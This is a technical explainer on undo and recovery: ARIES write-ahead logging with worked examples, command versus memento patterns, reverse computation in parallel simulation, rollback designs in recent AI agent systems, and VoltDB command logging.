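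ARIES gives each log record a higher log sequence number (LSN) than the one before. Each record also contains the LSN of the same transaction's previous record, so a rollback can work backwards through the transaction's changes. When the database changes a page, it stores the log record's LSN on the page. During redo, if the page's LSN is lower than a record's, the page still lacks that record's change.

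The write-ahead rule requires the database to save at least the undo part of every log record about a changed page to stable storage (storage that survives a crash) before the page replaces the old version on disk. A transaction can't finish committing until the redo parts of its records are in stable storage too. The LSN on the page makes the rule simple to enforce, because the database only has to write the log up to that number before it writes the page. If a change is too large for one log record and the database splits it, the database must write the undo part first. Otherwise, a crash between the two parts could leave a change that recovery can redo but not undo.

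After a crash, ARIES goes through the log in three passes.

1. Analysis reads forward from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint in ARIES lists the transactions in progress and the pages whose latest changes may not be on disk. This pass brings both lists up to date and finds the point where redo must begin.
2. Redo reads forward from that point and repeats every change that its page lacks, even if the transaction never committed. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. It returns the database to its state at the moment of the crash.
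3. Undo reads backward and reverses the changes of unfinished transactions, latest first.

For each change it reverses, the database writes a compensation log record (CLR), which describes the reversal and points to the transaction's next record to undo. Despite the name, a CLR usually describes restoring data, not a substitute such as a refund. ARIES may redo a CLR but never undoes one, so a CLR needs no before-image. According to SQLskills' *The SQL Server Transaction Log, Part 4*, the log records that SQL Server writes during a rollback also contain only the after-image.

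### Seven log records and two crashes

Suppose customer 412, on page 5, has a credit of 120, and customer 733, on page 8, has a credit of 50. Transaction T1 adds 30 to the first and 25 to the second but never commits. Transaction T2 adds 10 to customer 412's credit and commits.

| LSN | Transaction | Log record | Previous LSN | Next to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | T1 | Page 5, customer 412: add 30 | none | |
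| 20 | T2 | Page 5, customer 412: add 10 | none | |
| 30 | T1 | Page 8, customer 733: add 25 | 10 | |
| 40 | T2 | Commit | 20 | |
| | | *First crash* | | |
| 50 | T1 | CLR. Page 8, customer 733: subtract 25 | 30 | 10 |
| | | *Second crash* | | |
| 60 | T1 | CLR. Page 5, customer 412: subtract 30 | 50 | none |
| 70 | T1 | End | 60 | |

By the first crash, the database had written page 5 to disk once, just after T1's addition. It had not written page 8 at all. The two pages then go through these states, with the page's LSN in brackets:

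| Moment | Credit of 412 on page 5 | Credit of 733 on page 8 |
|---|---|---|
| On disk at the first crash | 150 (10) | 50 (0) |
| After the first redo pass | 160 (20) | 75 (30) |
| On disk at the second crash | 150 (10) | 50 (50) |
| After the second redo pass | 160 (20) | 50 (50) |
| After the second undo pass | 130 (60) | 50 (50) |

In the first recovery, analysis finds that T2 committed and T1 did not. Redo skips record 10 because page 5 already has that LSN. It applies record 20, which brings the credit to 160, and then record 30, even though undo will soon reverse that change by T1. Undo starts with T1's latest record, subtracts the 25 and writes CLR 50, which points to record 10 as the next to undo. The database writes page 8 to disk, and the computer crashes again before recovery reaches record 10.

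The second recovery repeats the addition of 10 on page 5 but does not change page 8, because the page's LSN of 50 shows that it already includes both the addition of 25 and its reversal. T1's latest record is now CLR 50. Undo follows that record's pointer directly to record 10, subtracts 30 and finishes. Without the CLR, recovery would have subtracted the 25 again and left customer 733 with 25.

If the second crash had come before CLR 50 reached stable storage, the write-ahead rule would have kept the reversed page 8 off the disk too, and recovery would have undone record 30 as if for the first time.

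T1 made two changes, so its rollback produces two CLRs, however often the computer crashes during it. Some older systems had no such limit. Mohan and colleagues report that IBM's DB2 and Tandem's Encompass undid their own CLRs after each new crash, so in the worst case the number of log records grew exponentially, and that this repeated undoing had caused severe problems for real customers. A fixed limit also lets a database reserve enough log space for every rollback in advance. Sudarshan warns in the lecture slides *ARIES Recovery Algorithm* of a "BIG problem" if that space is missing.

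Some earlier systems redid only the committed transactions, which avoids redoing T1's changes just to undo them. But once recovery skips a record, the page's LSN no longer shows which changes the page contains. Suppose the changes to page 5 had never reached the disk, so the page still held 120 with an LSN of 0. Skipping T1 and redoing T2 gives 130 and sets the page's LSN to 20. The undo pass then checks record 10 and, because the page's LSN is higher, treats T1's addition as present. It subtracts 30 that was never added, which leaves 100. Mohan and colleagues point out that the shortcut can work if transactions lock whole pages, as in DB2 at the time, but not if two transactions may change different records on the same page.

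### When writing the before-image back is wrong

Customer 412's credit ended at 130 because ARIES subtracted T1's 30. If the log had held before-images instead, the database would have restored the credit to 120, its value before T1's addition, and erased T2's committed addition of 10. The before-image is an accurate copy of the earlier credit, but it is no longer the right value to restore. The right value is what the credit would be if T2 had run without T1. No log record contains that number, so the database has to calculate it by subtracting T1's 30 from the current credit of 160.

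After-images can cause the same kind of error. Mohan and colleagues describe a value that starts at 0. Transaction T1 adds 1, transaction T2 adds 2, T1 rolls back and T2 commits. If recovery ignores T1 and writes T2's after-image, the result is 3 instead of 2, because that image includes T1's addition.

A database can make before-images safe by giving T1 an exclusive lock on the credit until T1 commits. T2 then has to wait, so no other transaction can change the value between the before-image and the undo. This is acceptable for a phone number but works badly for a bank branch's running total, because the many transactions that update it all day would have to queue. Databases can therefore use a lock that lets several transactions add and subtract at once but lets none overwrite the value. With such locks, Rothermel and Mohan (1989), in *ARIES/NT*, say that before- and after-image logging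 "will not work", and the log must hold operations instead, for which it is enough to record the operation and the amount.

Undoing by subtraction also depends on the lock. If T2 had set the credit to 200 instead of adding 10, subtracting 30 would have produced 170, which nobody intended.

The same difficulty arises in the database's own bookkeeping. Databases keep a rough map of how full each page is, in steps such as "at least 25%". Mohan and colleagues imagine a transaction that takes a page from 23% to 27% full, which changes the map's entry from 0% to 25%. A second transaction then takes the page to 35%, and the entry stays the same. If the first transaction rolls back, the page is 31% full, so the entry should still be 25%, and restoring its before-image of 0% would be wrong. ARIES therefore recalculates the entry from the page's current state during undo.

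### When the record has moved

Sometimes the logged old value is right but its address is out of date. Most databases find records through a B-tree, a tree of pages that keeps keys in sorted order so that a search can get from the root page to the right leaf page in a few steps. When a leaf page fills up, the database splits it and moves some of its keys to a new page.

Mohan and colleagues give the example of a transaction that inserts a key on page 10. Before it commits, another transaction moves the key to page 20. Then the first transaction rolls back. Restoring the before-image of page 10 would bring back other keys that have since moved to page 20 and erase anything added to page 10 in the meantime. Deleting the key from page 10 would also fail, because the key is no longer there. ARIES searches the tree again from the root, finds the key on page 20, deletes it there and writes a CLR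 for a deletion on page 20.

The rollback leaves the split in place, since other transactions may already be using the new page. ARIES ends the split with a dummy CLR whose pointer makes a later rollback skip the split's log records. Graefe prefers to treat the split as a small transaction that commits separately. Either way, the undo restores the index's contents but not its layout. Graefe calls this "updating back" to the original contents.

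The B-tree example also shows why ARIES ties redo to a page but allows undo to be logical. Redo repeats each page's changes in their original order. When it reaches the insertion on page 10, that page is in the same state as before the original insertion, so the page number is still correct. Recovery doesn't need to search the tree, parts of which may still be out of date. It can also repair several pages in parallel, or rebuild one damaged page from a backup.

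Undo has no such guarantee, because it reverses an old change while keeping newer ones by other transactions. The key may have moved to another page, so ARIES has to search the tree for it. The search works because redo has already made the tree consistent. Once ARIES has found the key, it records the deletion in the CLR as a change to page 20, so any later recovery can redo it without another search.

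### Logical undo still needs the old data

ARIES is still not a command log. Although undo finds its target logically, the log record must supply whatever data the reversal has to write. The record of an addition must include the amount, and the record of a deleted key or a replaced phone number must include the old data as well as the name of the operation. Lyu and colleagues apply the same rule to agents by having a tool save a database's structure and rows just before it runs the command DROP DATABASE foo.

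Databases have their own versions of soft delete, which avoid copying deleted data into the log by keeping the data in place. Graefe describes ghost records, which a transaction marks as invalid with a single bit instead of removing them. Queries ignore them, and undo only has to change the bit back. The database keeps the record's space until the transaction commits, so another record can't take it and make a rollback fail. A separate transaction removes the ghosts later. ARIES similarly postpones erasing a file until the transaction is certain to commit, which avoids logging the file's complete contents.

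### What an agent calling outside services lacks

ARIES can undo only transactions that have not committed. When an agent changes a phone number through an outside service, the service's database has normally committed the change by the time the agent receives a reply. That database may have logged the old number, but it will not roll the change back for the agent. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, delays external effects until the whole task commits, and after that no longer treats them as ordinary recoverable state. For calls that take effect immediately, the agent needs its own undo records and has to use them in conditions ARIES was not designed for.

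A database holds a transaction's locks on changed data until the transaction ends, so no other transaction can make an incompatible change before the undo. An agent usually can't lock a customer's record in someone else's service for the length of a task, let alone until a manager reviews the work the next morning. If a colleague corrects the phone number to 555-0123 overnight, restoring the original 555-0142 erases the correction. Changes by other agents can cause the same problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents when their actions interleave.

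ARIES also relies on the log covering every change to the data. If different data have different logs, Mohan and colleagues require a form of two-phase commit, in which all participants confirm that they can commit before any of them commits. Mail services, file stores and payment providers seldom offer agents such a protocol. People and other programs also change the same data, and the agent's log does not record those changes.

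The customer's record also doesn't carry an LSN from the agent's log. Suppose the connection drops during the call that adds 30 to a credit of 120. ARIES would compare two LSNs to find out whether the addition had taken effect. The agent can't, and if it subtracts 30 after an addition that never happened, the customer is left with 90. Writing the request to a local log first doesn't solve this. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a local record can't replace a missing record at the service, which would have to store it together with the change. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, reviews earlier designs for handling external effects and also finds a local transaction or replay log insufficient by itself. If a service gives each record a version number, that number can partly replace the LSN, since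 a change in it at least shows that somebody has written to the record.

Finally, a database controls when each page reaches the disk, so it can apply the write-ahead rule to every change. An agent can at best log an undo record before sending a call, and it cannot control what else the service changes in response. A database can also count on being able to carry out the undo, because it has reserved the log space and needs no permission. For an agent, the undo is another call to the service. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes that such a call depends on permissions and on other operations, and can itself fail. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that measured rollback of tools' side effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

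An agent's undo can therefore stop halfway, as the recovery of T1 did at the second crash, and here the ARIES method does carry over. The software can log each reversal when the service confirms it, along with a pointer to the next call to reverse, and resume from there. If the connection fails before the service confirms a reversal such as a subtraction, the software has to find out whether it took effect before repeating it.

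## Choosing between an inverse command and a saved state

An agent can't use a service's own database log, so somebody has to write an undo for each of the agent's tools. Developers of text editors and drawing programs have long had the same job, because users expect Ctrl+Z to reverse their last action. *Design Patterns*, a 1994 book by Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, describes two designs for undo. In the command pattern, the program runs an opposite action, while in the memento pattern it restores a saved copy. Databases make a similar choice between logical and physical undo.

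### The two patterns in a text editor

In the command pattern, each action is an object, which is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it. The object holds the action's arguments, a function that carries the action out and a function that reverses it. The program keeps a list of the commands it has executed, and each press of Ctrl+Z undoes the latest one. ADTmag's *To Do Or Not To Do* (1999) builds such a command for inserting text. In pseudocode:

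```
command InsertText(document, text, position)
    execute:  document.insert(text, position)
    undo:     document.delete(position, length of text)
```

If the document reads "Hello World.", inserting "Wonderful " at position 6 gives "Hello Wonderful World.", and undo deletes the ten characters that start at position 6. The command stores no old text because inserting doesn't remove any.

In the memento pattern, an object hands out a copy of its state and can later restore its state from that copy. UAH's *Design Patterns*, a university course page, calls this object the originator and uses the term caretaker for the part of the program that requests the copy. The caretaker keeps the copy without reading its contents, so the originator's internal workings stay private.

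```
saved = document.save()
document.replace_all("colour", "color")
document.restore(saved)                  # undo
```

Mitsch's *Software Design Patterns* gives "Replace All" as its example of a command that is hard to reverse. Suppose a document contains both "colour" and "color", and the command changes every "colour" to "color". Changing every "color" back to "colour" would also alter the ones that were "color" from the start. Restoring a copy saved before the replacement avoids this problem.

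### Both patterns applied to set_phone

A bare command object for the phone number has a gap in it:

```
command SetPhone(customer, new_number)
    execute:  service.set_phone(customer, new_number)
    undo:     service.set_phone(customer, ???)
```

A memento of the customer's record fills the gap, if the service can export and import records:

```
saved = service.export(412)
service.set_phone(412, "555-0199")
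service.import(412, saved)               # undo
```

But this undo restores the entire record. If a colleague has corrected the customer's postal address in the meantime, the import erases the correction. A better design is a command that saves a very small memento when it executes:

```
command SetPhone(customer, new_number)
    execute:  old_number = service.get_phone(customer)
              service.set_phone(customer, new_number)
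    undo:     service.set_phone(customer, old_number)
```

Programmers commonly combine the command and memento patterns. Gühl (2008), in *Software Engineering DP-10*, notes that a command can use a memento to keep the state its undo needs, and Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, recommends the combination for a general undo and redo facility. A command needs saved state when its inverse depends on information that would otherwise be lost. The rest of the program calls execute and undo in the same way whether or not a command has saved anything, so an agent's undo log can hold a subtraction for add_credit and the previous phone number for set_phone.

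The command has to read the old number when it executes, not when the agent creates the command, because the call may wait an hour for a manager's approval and somebody else may change the number in the meantime. For the same reason, a redo has to save the number again.

### A rule for choosing

| Question | Inverse command | Saved state |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call have an exact inverse in every situation it may meet? | Suitable only if it does | Suitable either way |
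| Does the arithmetic round, or stop at a limit? | May produce a slightly different value | Brings back the exact value |
| How much data does the call change? | Record can stay small | Record grows with the data |
| Might somebody undo this action but keep later ones? | Works if later changes don't interfere | Erases later changes to anything the copy covers |

Restoring the exact value matters more than keeping the log compact. Rounding can make an inverse that looks exact restore the wrong value. If an agent halves a price of $9.99, the shop's software rounds the result to $5.00, and doubling that gives $10.00. Computers also round when they store fractions in binary. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.2 to 0.1 and then subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.10000000000000003. One such error rarely matters, but errors can build up over a long series of reversals, which Packt's *TypeScript Design Patterns*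 gives as a reason to prefer snapshots.

If the data is small, saving it is often simpler even when an inverse exists. SJSU's *Mementos*, a set of course notes, says that writing an undo for every type of command can be a lot of work. It suggests saving the data before each command if there is little of it, or little that the program can't recalculate. If twenty tools change a customer record, a developer then needs only one way to save and restore the record instead of twenty inverses, which also leaves fewer chances for mistakes.

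Saved copies are less practical when the data is large. An agent that moves 10,000 photographs to another folder needs only a list of the old paths to reverse the move, so it doesn't need to copy the photographs. If the agent deletes them, there is no exact inverse and a copy would take up a lot of storage, so a soft delete may be the best solution.

An inverse is usually the better choice when one action must be undone out of order. *Command Pattern*, a summary of the pattern's uses, calls an opposite action an anti-command and gives x-- (subtract one) as the anti-command of x++ (add one). A program can run an anti-command even if other commands have followed, as ARIES did when it subtracted 30 from customer 412's credit after a later addition. Some inverses must first be adjusted for later changes. If the user inserts "Wonderful " and then types "Oh! " at the start of the text, undoing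 only the first insertion should leave "Oh! Hello World.", but deleting ten characters from position 6 leaves "Oh! Heful World." The editor has to move the deletion four places to the right. Restoring the copy saved before the first insertion would also remove the "Oh! ", leaving "Hello World."

*Baseline* (2025), which proposes a way to record the history of data as a series of operations, defines the goal of such a selective undo as the state that would have resulted if that one operation had never happened but all the later ones had. It calculates the inverse of the old operation and adjusts it for the later ones. If a later operation wrote to the same place, the undo does nothing. For customer 412, undoing the agent's change of phone number would have no effect if a colleague had since entered 555-0123. A saved state can follow this rule too, but only if it covers a single field. The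 more data a copy covers, the more likely somebody has since changed part of it.

There is little reason to choose when the value is small and the change has an exact inverse, as with the customer's credit. The log can hold both the addition of 30 and the old credit of 120. Subtracting 30 should then give 120. If it doesn't, somebody else may have changed the credit, or the service may not have added exactly 30.

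### Reverse computation in parallel simulation

Researchers in parallel simulation have compared measurements of the two approaches. A parallel simulation divides a model, such as a telephone network, among many processors. In an optimistic simulation, each processor runs without waiting for the others. If it receives an event that should have come earlier, it has to roll back the events it has already processed. The usual method was state saving, which copies the data before each event. Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto (1999), in *Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation*, rolled back by running the inverse of each event instead.

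Their introductory example simulates a multiplexer, a network device that merges several streams of data packets into one. The program keeps the queue's length, the number of packets sent, the number lost, and a table of how many packets arrived at each queue length. When a packet arrives and the queue has room, the program adds one to the table entry for the current length, then adds one to the length. If the queue is full, it adds one to the number lost.

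All of these steps are additions, but the final state is not always enough to reverse them. If the queue can hold 100 packets and now holds 100, the last packet may have taken the final place, or it may have arrived when the queue was already full. One saved bit, recording which branch the program took, distinguishes the two cases. The reverse code reads the bit and subtracts in the opposite order, starting with the queue length so that it then corrects the right table entry. Copying the state would take 103 words of memory for each event, whereas the bits fit in one word. In an agent's log, the flag that records whether an upsert created or updated a record serves the same purpose.

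They worked out an upper limit on the saved bits for each type of program statement:

| Statement | Saved bits needed at most |
|---|---|
| Add to or subtract from a variable | 0 |
| Choose between two branches | 1, plus the larger requirement of the two branches |
| Choose among *n* branches | log₂ *n*, plus the largest requirement of any branch |
| Repeat some steps up to *n* times | log₂ *n* for the count, plus *n* times the requirement of the steps |
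| Jump to one place from any of *n* others | log₂(*n* + 1) |
| Overwrite a variable of *k* bytes | 8*k* |

The last row is a complete before-image. Carothers and colleagues say that reverse computation can "degenerate" into state saving if a model contains many such assignments. They also list multiplication and division among the operations that need no saved data, but say that zero and numbers too large or small to store need special treatment.

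Some operations look worse than they are. Simulations use random numbers constantly, and the program code that generates them discards remainders and overwrites the previous value. Taken line by line, it would need a before-image each time. But the generator that Carothers and colleagues used combines four sequences of the form

*x*ₙ = *a* · *x*ₙ₋₁ mod *m*

where *m* is a prime number and "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. Each sequence can run backwards:

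*x*ₙ₋₁ = *b* · *x*ₙ mod *m*, where *b* = *a*^(*m*−2) mod *m*

For instance, if *m* = 7 and *a* = 3, then *b* = 5. The generator goes from 4 to 5, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying by *b* recovers the 4, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 4. Without an inverse, the Mersenne Twister, another popular generator, would require 2,496 bytes of saved state per event.

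An agent's tool that moves row 7 of a spreadsheet to the top overwrites seven rows. Moving the top row back to position 7 reverses the entire call, and the number 7 is already in the arguments, so there is no need to save the seven before-images that a list of changed cells would suggest.

The researchers tested the method on a computer with 16 processors. They compared hand-written and automatically generated reverse code with three kinds of state saving, which copied the entire state before every event, the entire state every few events, or only the values about to change. Hand-written reverse code processed more than four times as many events per second as full copying on a network of multiplexers, and more than five times as many on a model of a mobile phone network with 14,400 cells. Automatically generated code was slightly slower than hand-written code. The earlier workshop version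 of the paper reported gains of up to threefold and presented the method as a supplement to state saving, not a general replacement.

Most of the gain came from using less memory. The processors' counters showed that state saving caused many more cache misses, in which a processor waits for data from slower memory. Saving only the changed values, the closest of the three methods to an agent's before-images, did no better than copying the whole state. Each simulated element's state was only 80 or 112 bytes, so the work of logging an address with every old value cancelled the benefit.

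These speeds are a poor guide for agents. An event in the multiplexer model took a few microseconds, while a tool call over a network commonly takes thousands of times longer, so the time to copy a phone number in memory hardly matters. The table of saved bits is more useful because its values depend only on what each operation destroys.

The disadvantages that Carothers and colleagues report also apply to agents. Reversing arithmetic with fractions can leave rounding errors. Reverse computation also has to undo events one at a time, from last to first, while a saved copy lets a simulation return directly to the earliest state it needs. If an agent has edited a file forty times, restoring the original copy takes one write. Inverse edits would take forty steps, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the rest.

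### Three agent systems from 2026

GoEX (2024), by Shishir Patil and colleagues, was an early runtime with undo for language-model agents. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using git, a version-control program, to find changed files. For calls to outside services, GoEX proposes trial runs and a "Reversion Set" that a language model fills in. Three systems from 2026 take different approaches to choosing between an inverse command and a saved state.

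*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for existing agent software that relies on inverse commands. It logs the arguments and result of every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it when the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If that also fails, it uses the log to call a compensating tool for each completed action, starting with the most recent.

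The software needs to know which tool compensates for an action and where to find that tool's inputs. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation reference from the logged result of the booking. The application's developer can declare both the compensating tool and the source of its inputs. The maker of an MCP tool can name the compensating tool in an annotation, x-compensation-tool. If neither has done so, a language model picks the tool and its inputs.

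This suits bookings, because the log contains everything the cancellation needs. It suits set_phone less well, because the log entry lacks the old number. The language model can look for the number in earlier calls, but may find an outdated one. RAC has no step that reads the old value just before the write.

A tool without a known compensation causes a more serious problem, because the software assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error would block harmless tools such as print, which has no "unprint". But if an agent deletes a file and has no tool to undelete it, the rollback skips the deletion as if it had been a read. It would be safer for the developer to mark harmless tools explicitly and for the software to report any other tool that lacks a compensation. The software also rolls back everything or nothing, so a user can't keep the flight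 and cancel only the hotel.

In the most relevant test, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking is set up to fail and the agent must then cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC passed two of three runs. SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole task in advance, passed one, and ordinary agents without an undo mechanism passed none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that logging every call doesn't guarantee a correct reversal. A language model chose the compensating tools in these runs, and there are no results for this task with pairs declared by a developer.

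*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that uses saved states. Whenever one of its tools creates, changes or deletes a file, OpenDev records the type of operation, the path, the time, an identifier and the file's earlier content. The undo command reverses the latest recorded operation by deleting a created file, writing back a changed file's earlier content or restoring a deleted file.

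OpenDev keeps these records in memory and discards the oldest once there are more than 50. Bui says users rarely need to go back further than the last dozen or so. That may be true of a person correcting a recent mistake, but if an agent rewrites 60 files in one task, the records for the first ten are no longer in memory. OpenDev also writes the records to a file on disk, but if the write fails, the agent carries on.

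The list also misses changes made outside OpenDev's own file tools. If the agent runs a shell command that installs a package, the installer may change other files without leaving a record. OpenDev therefore takes a snapshot of the project at each step that modifies files and stores it in a hidden git repository separate from the user's own. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the snapshot and restores the ones that differ. The snapshots leave out files that the project tells git to ignore, which typically means bulky build products but could also include a local settings file.

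Saving whole files makes sense for OpenDev. Source files are usually small, and shell commands can do almost anything, so nobody could write an inverse for each one. This approach would not work for a customer database on someone else's server, where OpenDev can't copy the files.

**CoAgent.** Lyu and colleagues combine the two patterns. Every tool that changes something in CoAgent has three parts:

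1. *Prepare* runs just before the change and saves whatever the reversal will need in a temporary directory.
2. *Exec* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* is a self-contained script that should restore the earlier state.

For set_phone, prepare would read 555-0142, exec would write 555-0199, and reverse would write 555-0142 back. The tool's author decides how much to save. For a tool that changes how many copies of a program run on a server cluster, prepare needs to save only the old number. Some tools, such as those that send mail or make payments, can't have a reverse, and their author marks them "unrecoverable". CoAgent puts its agents in a fixed order and holds back an unrecoverable call until every earlier agent has finished. It deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, so a manager who finds a mistake the next morning can't use that data to reverse it.

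Writing three parts for every tool is a lot of work, so CoAgent gives the job to another agent, the ToolSmith, which may read the target system but not change it. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 71 tasks of finding and repairing faults in three applications on a server cluster. The ToolSmith started with no tools and built 25. Of these, 13 only read data, and the other 12 made changes and had a reverse that could be executed. Agents using the tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed its own shell commands. They also took 20% less time and cost 14% less.

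Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher pass rate to the list of tools, which acted as a checklist (a tool for listing a service's ports, for example, prompted the agent to compare them), so the pass rate is not evidence that the undo works. They don't report running the 12 reverse scripts and checking that each one restored the earlier state. CoAgent uses reverses mainly when several agents' changes take effect in the wrong order, so it had little occasion to use them in these tasks, each of which had a single agent. Separate tests with two competing agents offer some indirect support, because the software could use reverses to back out of conflicts and the researchers checked the final state against written conditions.

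The twelve-out-of-twelve result also depends on the kind of system. This type of server cluster keeps its settings in text descriptions that a tool can copy and reapply, and none of the tools sent mail or moved money. Even on a cluster, reapplying the old settings does not reverse what a program did while running with the new ones, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge.

| System | What it records | Who supplies the undo | Main gap |
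|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Arguments and results of each call | Developer, tool maker or language model | Overwritten values; tools with no known compensation |
| OpenDev | Earlier content of each file, plus project snapshots | OpenDev itself, in the same way for every file | Ignored files; anything outside the project |
| CoAgent | Whatever the tool's prepare step saves | The tool's author, often another agent | No reported check that each reverse restores the old state |

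For a tool that overwrites data on an outside service, CoAgent's three-part division is the best starting point of the three approaches, because it saves the old value even if the agent never read it. RAC's simpler log is enough for tools that create something and return its id.

### Undo contexts

In all three systems, the agent's side has to save or work out the information needed for an undo. Gyawali and colleagues suggest having the service do part of this work. Their paper sketches NaSh, a program that would let people operate a computer in ordinary language. For local files, NaSh would save the old version of each file that a command changes, much as OpenDev does. For outside services, they propose that developers write an undo routine alongside each operation and that each call return an undo context with its result. This context would contain the information needed to start an undo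 and any restrictions on it, such as a deadline.

A service might reply to set_phone with an undo code and state that the code is valid for 24 hours. The agent's log would store the code, and the service would keep the old number. This is close to the memento pattern, with the service as originator and the agent's log as caretaker. The agent wouldn't need permission to read the old number, and the service could save that number in the same database transaction that overwrites it.

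Services often call other services, and would then also have to combine the contexts they receive. If a travel agency's booking tool reserves a flight that the customer can cancel within 24 hours and a hotel room that the customer can cancel within 48, the agency should return a 24-hour deadline for the whole trip. Some operations would be only partly reversible. Gyawali and colleagues mention cloud services that could undo an action but not the payment for it.

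The proposal is speculative, and the paper does not test it. Its main weakness is that every service's developers would have to write and maintain undo routines. Until they do, an agent's log has to hold the old number.

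## When a command log plus a snapshot is enough

An agent's log doesn't need to hold customer 412's old phone number if someone copied the customer database the night before. An administrator can load the copy on a spare server and run every logged command before the agent's mistake, and the record there will show 555-0142 again. If the administrator then skips the mistaken command and runs the later ones, the spare server will hold the data as it would have been if the agent had never changed the number.

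This is the best argument for command logs, and it covers overwrites and deletions as well as additions. Call the snapshot *s* and the logged commands *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Just before command *k*, the data was in the state

*f*ₖ₋₁( … *f*₂(*f*₁(*s*)) … )

Replay runs every command forwards, so the commands don't have to be one-to-one and nobody has to write an inverse for each tool. The snapshot supplies the information that the commands lack, and is in effect one large before-image shared by all the later commands. Replay also keeps later additions to the same credit, which writing a before-image back would erase.

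### What replay requires

1. Take a snapshot and note the last command whose effects it includes.
2. Log every later command from every person and program that writes to the data, in the order in which the commands take effect, with their arguments and results.
3. To undo a command, load the latest snapshot that predates it into a separate copy.
4. Run the logged commands in order, except the unwanted one.
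5. Compare each result with the logged one, and explain any difference before anyone uses the repaired copy.

The log has to record every change. If a colleague corrects a postal address through a form that bypasses the log, the correction disappears during replay without an error message.

The commands have to be deterministic, meaning that each always has the same effect on the same data. A command that reads the clock, draws a random number or looks up today's exchange rate may have a different effect when replayed, so the log must also record the value it used the first time. A software update can also change a command's effect, for instance if the new version rounds prices differently.

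Replay order matters when two commands affect the same data. If the agent sets a phone number to 555-0199 and a colleague then changes it to 555-0123, replaying the commands in reverse order leaves 555-0199 instead of 555-0123. The right order can be hard to establish in a database that runs transactions concurrently. In *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases*, Malviya (2012) points out that some methods of isolating concurrent transactions don't guarantee that replaying them one by one in commit order reproduces the original result.

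Replay also must not repeat effects outside the system. Running send_email again would send the customer a second copy, so the replay software has to intercept such calls and return the logged reply.

### Command logging in VoltDB

VoltDB, which keeps its data in memory, meets these conditions by restricting how programs can write to it. Each transaction is a stored procedure, a small named program kept in the database. The command log records the procedure's name and arguments. VoltDB's *Command Logging and Recovery* describes these records as "the invocations, not the consequences". A procedure that changes thousands of rows still produces one short entry. After a crash, the database loads its latest snapshot and runs the logged procedures again.

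Each part of a VoltDB database runs its transactions one at a time, and replay follows the same order. The snapshot contains only committed changes, and a crash wipes any half-finished transaction from memory, so recovery has nothing to reverse and VoltDB needs no undo data on disk. But a transaction can also fail while the server is running. Malviya explains that VoltDB keeps a list of compensating actions in memory until the transaction ends, and it uses this list, not the command log, to reverse the failed transaction.

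*Rethinking main memory OLTP recovery* (Malviya, Weisberg and colleagues, 2014) compared command logging with a version of ARIES adapted to data in memory. On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a business taking orders, the system processed about 1.5 times as many transactions per second with command logging as with ARIES, and nearly as many as with no log. Malviya's thesis reports that ARIES wrote about ten times as much log data per transaction, but that cutting its records to 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, which made them useless for recovery, raised throughput only slightly. Much of the slowdown came from the processor time needed to build the records rather than from writing them to disk.

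Recovery was slower with the command log because the database had to repeat all the reads and calculations as well as the writes. On TPC-C, replay took about 1.5 times as long as with ARIES. On a simpler benchmark that simulates voting by phone, it took five times as long: the command log replayed roughly 100,000 transactions per second, compared with 500,000 for ARIES.

Command logging's speed advantage depends on very short transactions. When Malviya added one millisecond of computation to each, the ARIES version came within 5% of command logging on the voting benchmark and within 12% on TPC-C. With ten milliseconds, the gap was 2% or less on both, but replaying the command log had become orders of magnitude slower. Calls to outside services often take longer than ten milliseconds, so an agent would gain almost no speed by leaving data out of its log, and replay would be slow.

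More importantly, the benchmark concerns crash recovery and doesn't show that commands alone can be reversed. If an agent enters a wrong phone number and the server then crashes, VoltDB's recovery restores the wrong number, as it should. The benchmark also effectively compares commands with after-images as redo records, not with before-images. Malviya notes that the ARIES version could leave out before-images too, since VoltDB's design makes the undo pass unnecessary.

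VoltDB also discards older log entries once a new snapshot is complete, which suits crash recovery better than reversing mistakes. An administrator who discovers on Thursday that an agent made a mistake on Monday would need a snapshot from before the mistake and every command logged since that snapshot, so they would have to archive both.

### Mixing commands and values

Replay becomes slower still when a database spans several machines. If one fails, VoltDB's original method replays every machine's transactions in a single sequence, because data on the failed machine may depend on data elsewhere. *Adaptive Logging* (Yao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to reduce this work by replaying fewer transactions and storing values for some transactions.

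Their software logs which rows each transaction read or changed, then uses this record to replay only the transactions that the lost data depends on. In a test with eight database sites and about 240,000 committed transactions, 5% of which spanned more than one site, the original method had to replay 239,321 transactions after one site failed. Following the dependencies cut this to 35,642. In their tests, this change alone made recovery about five times faster.

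Storing values in the log shortens the remaining chains of dependent transactions. Suppose one transaction sets a price, another calculates a discount from it, and a third calculates a customer's total from the discount. If the log holds the discount, recovery can load it and rebuild the total without replaying the transaction that set the price. Adaptive logging writes an ARIES-style record for transactions like the one that calculates the discount, and an ordinary command for the rest. It chooses between them while the database is running by estimating how much replay each stored value would save, within a limit the user sets on extra disk writes.

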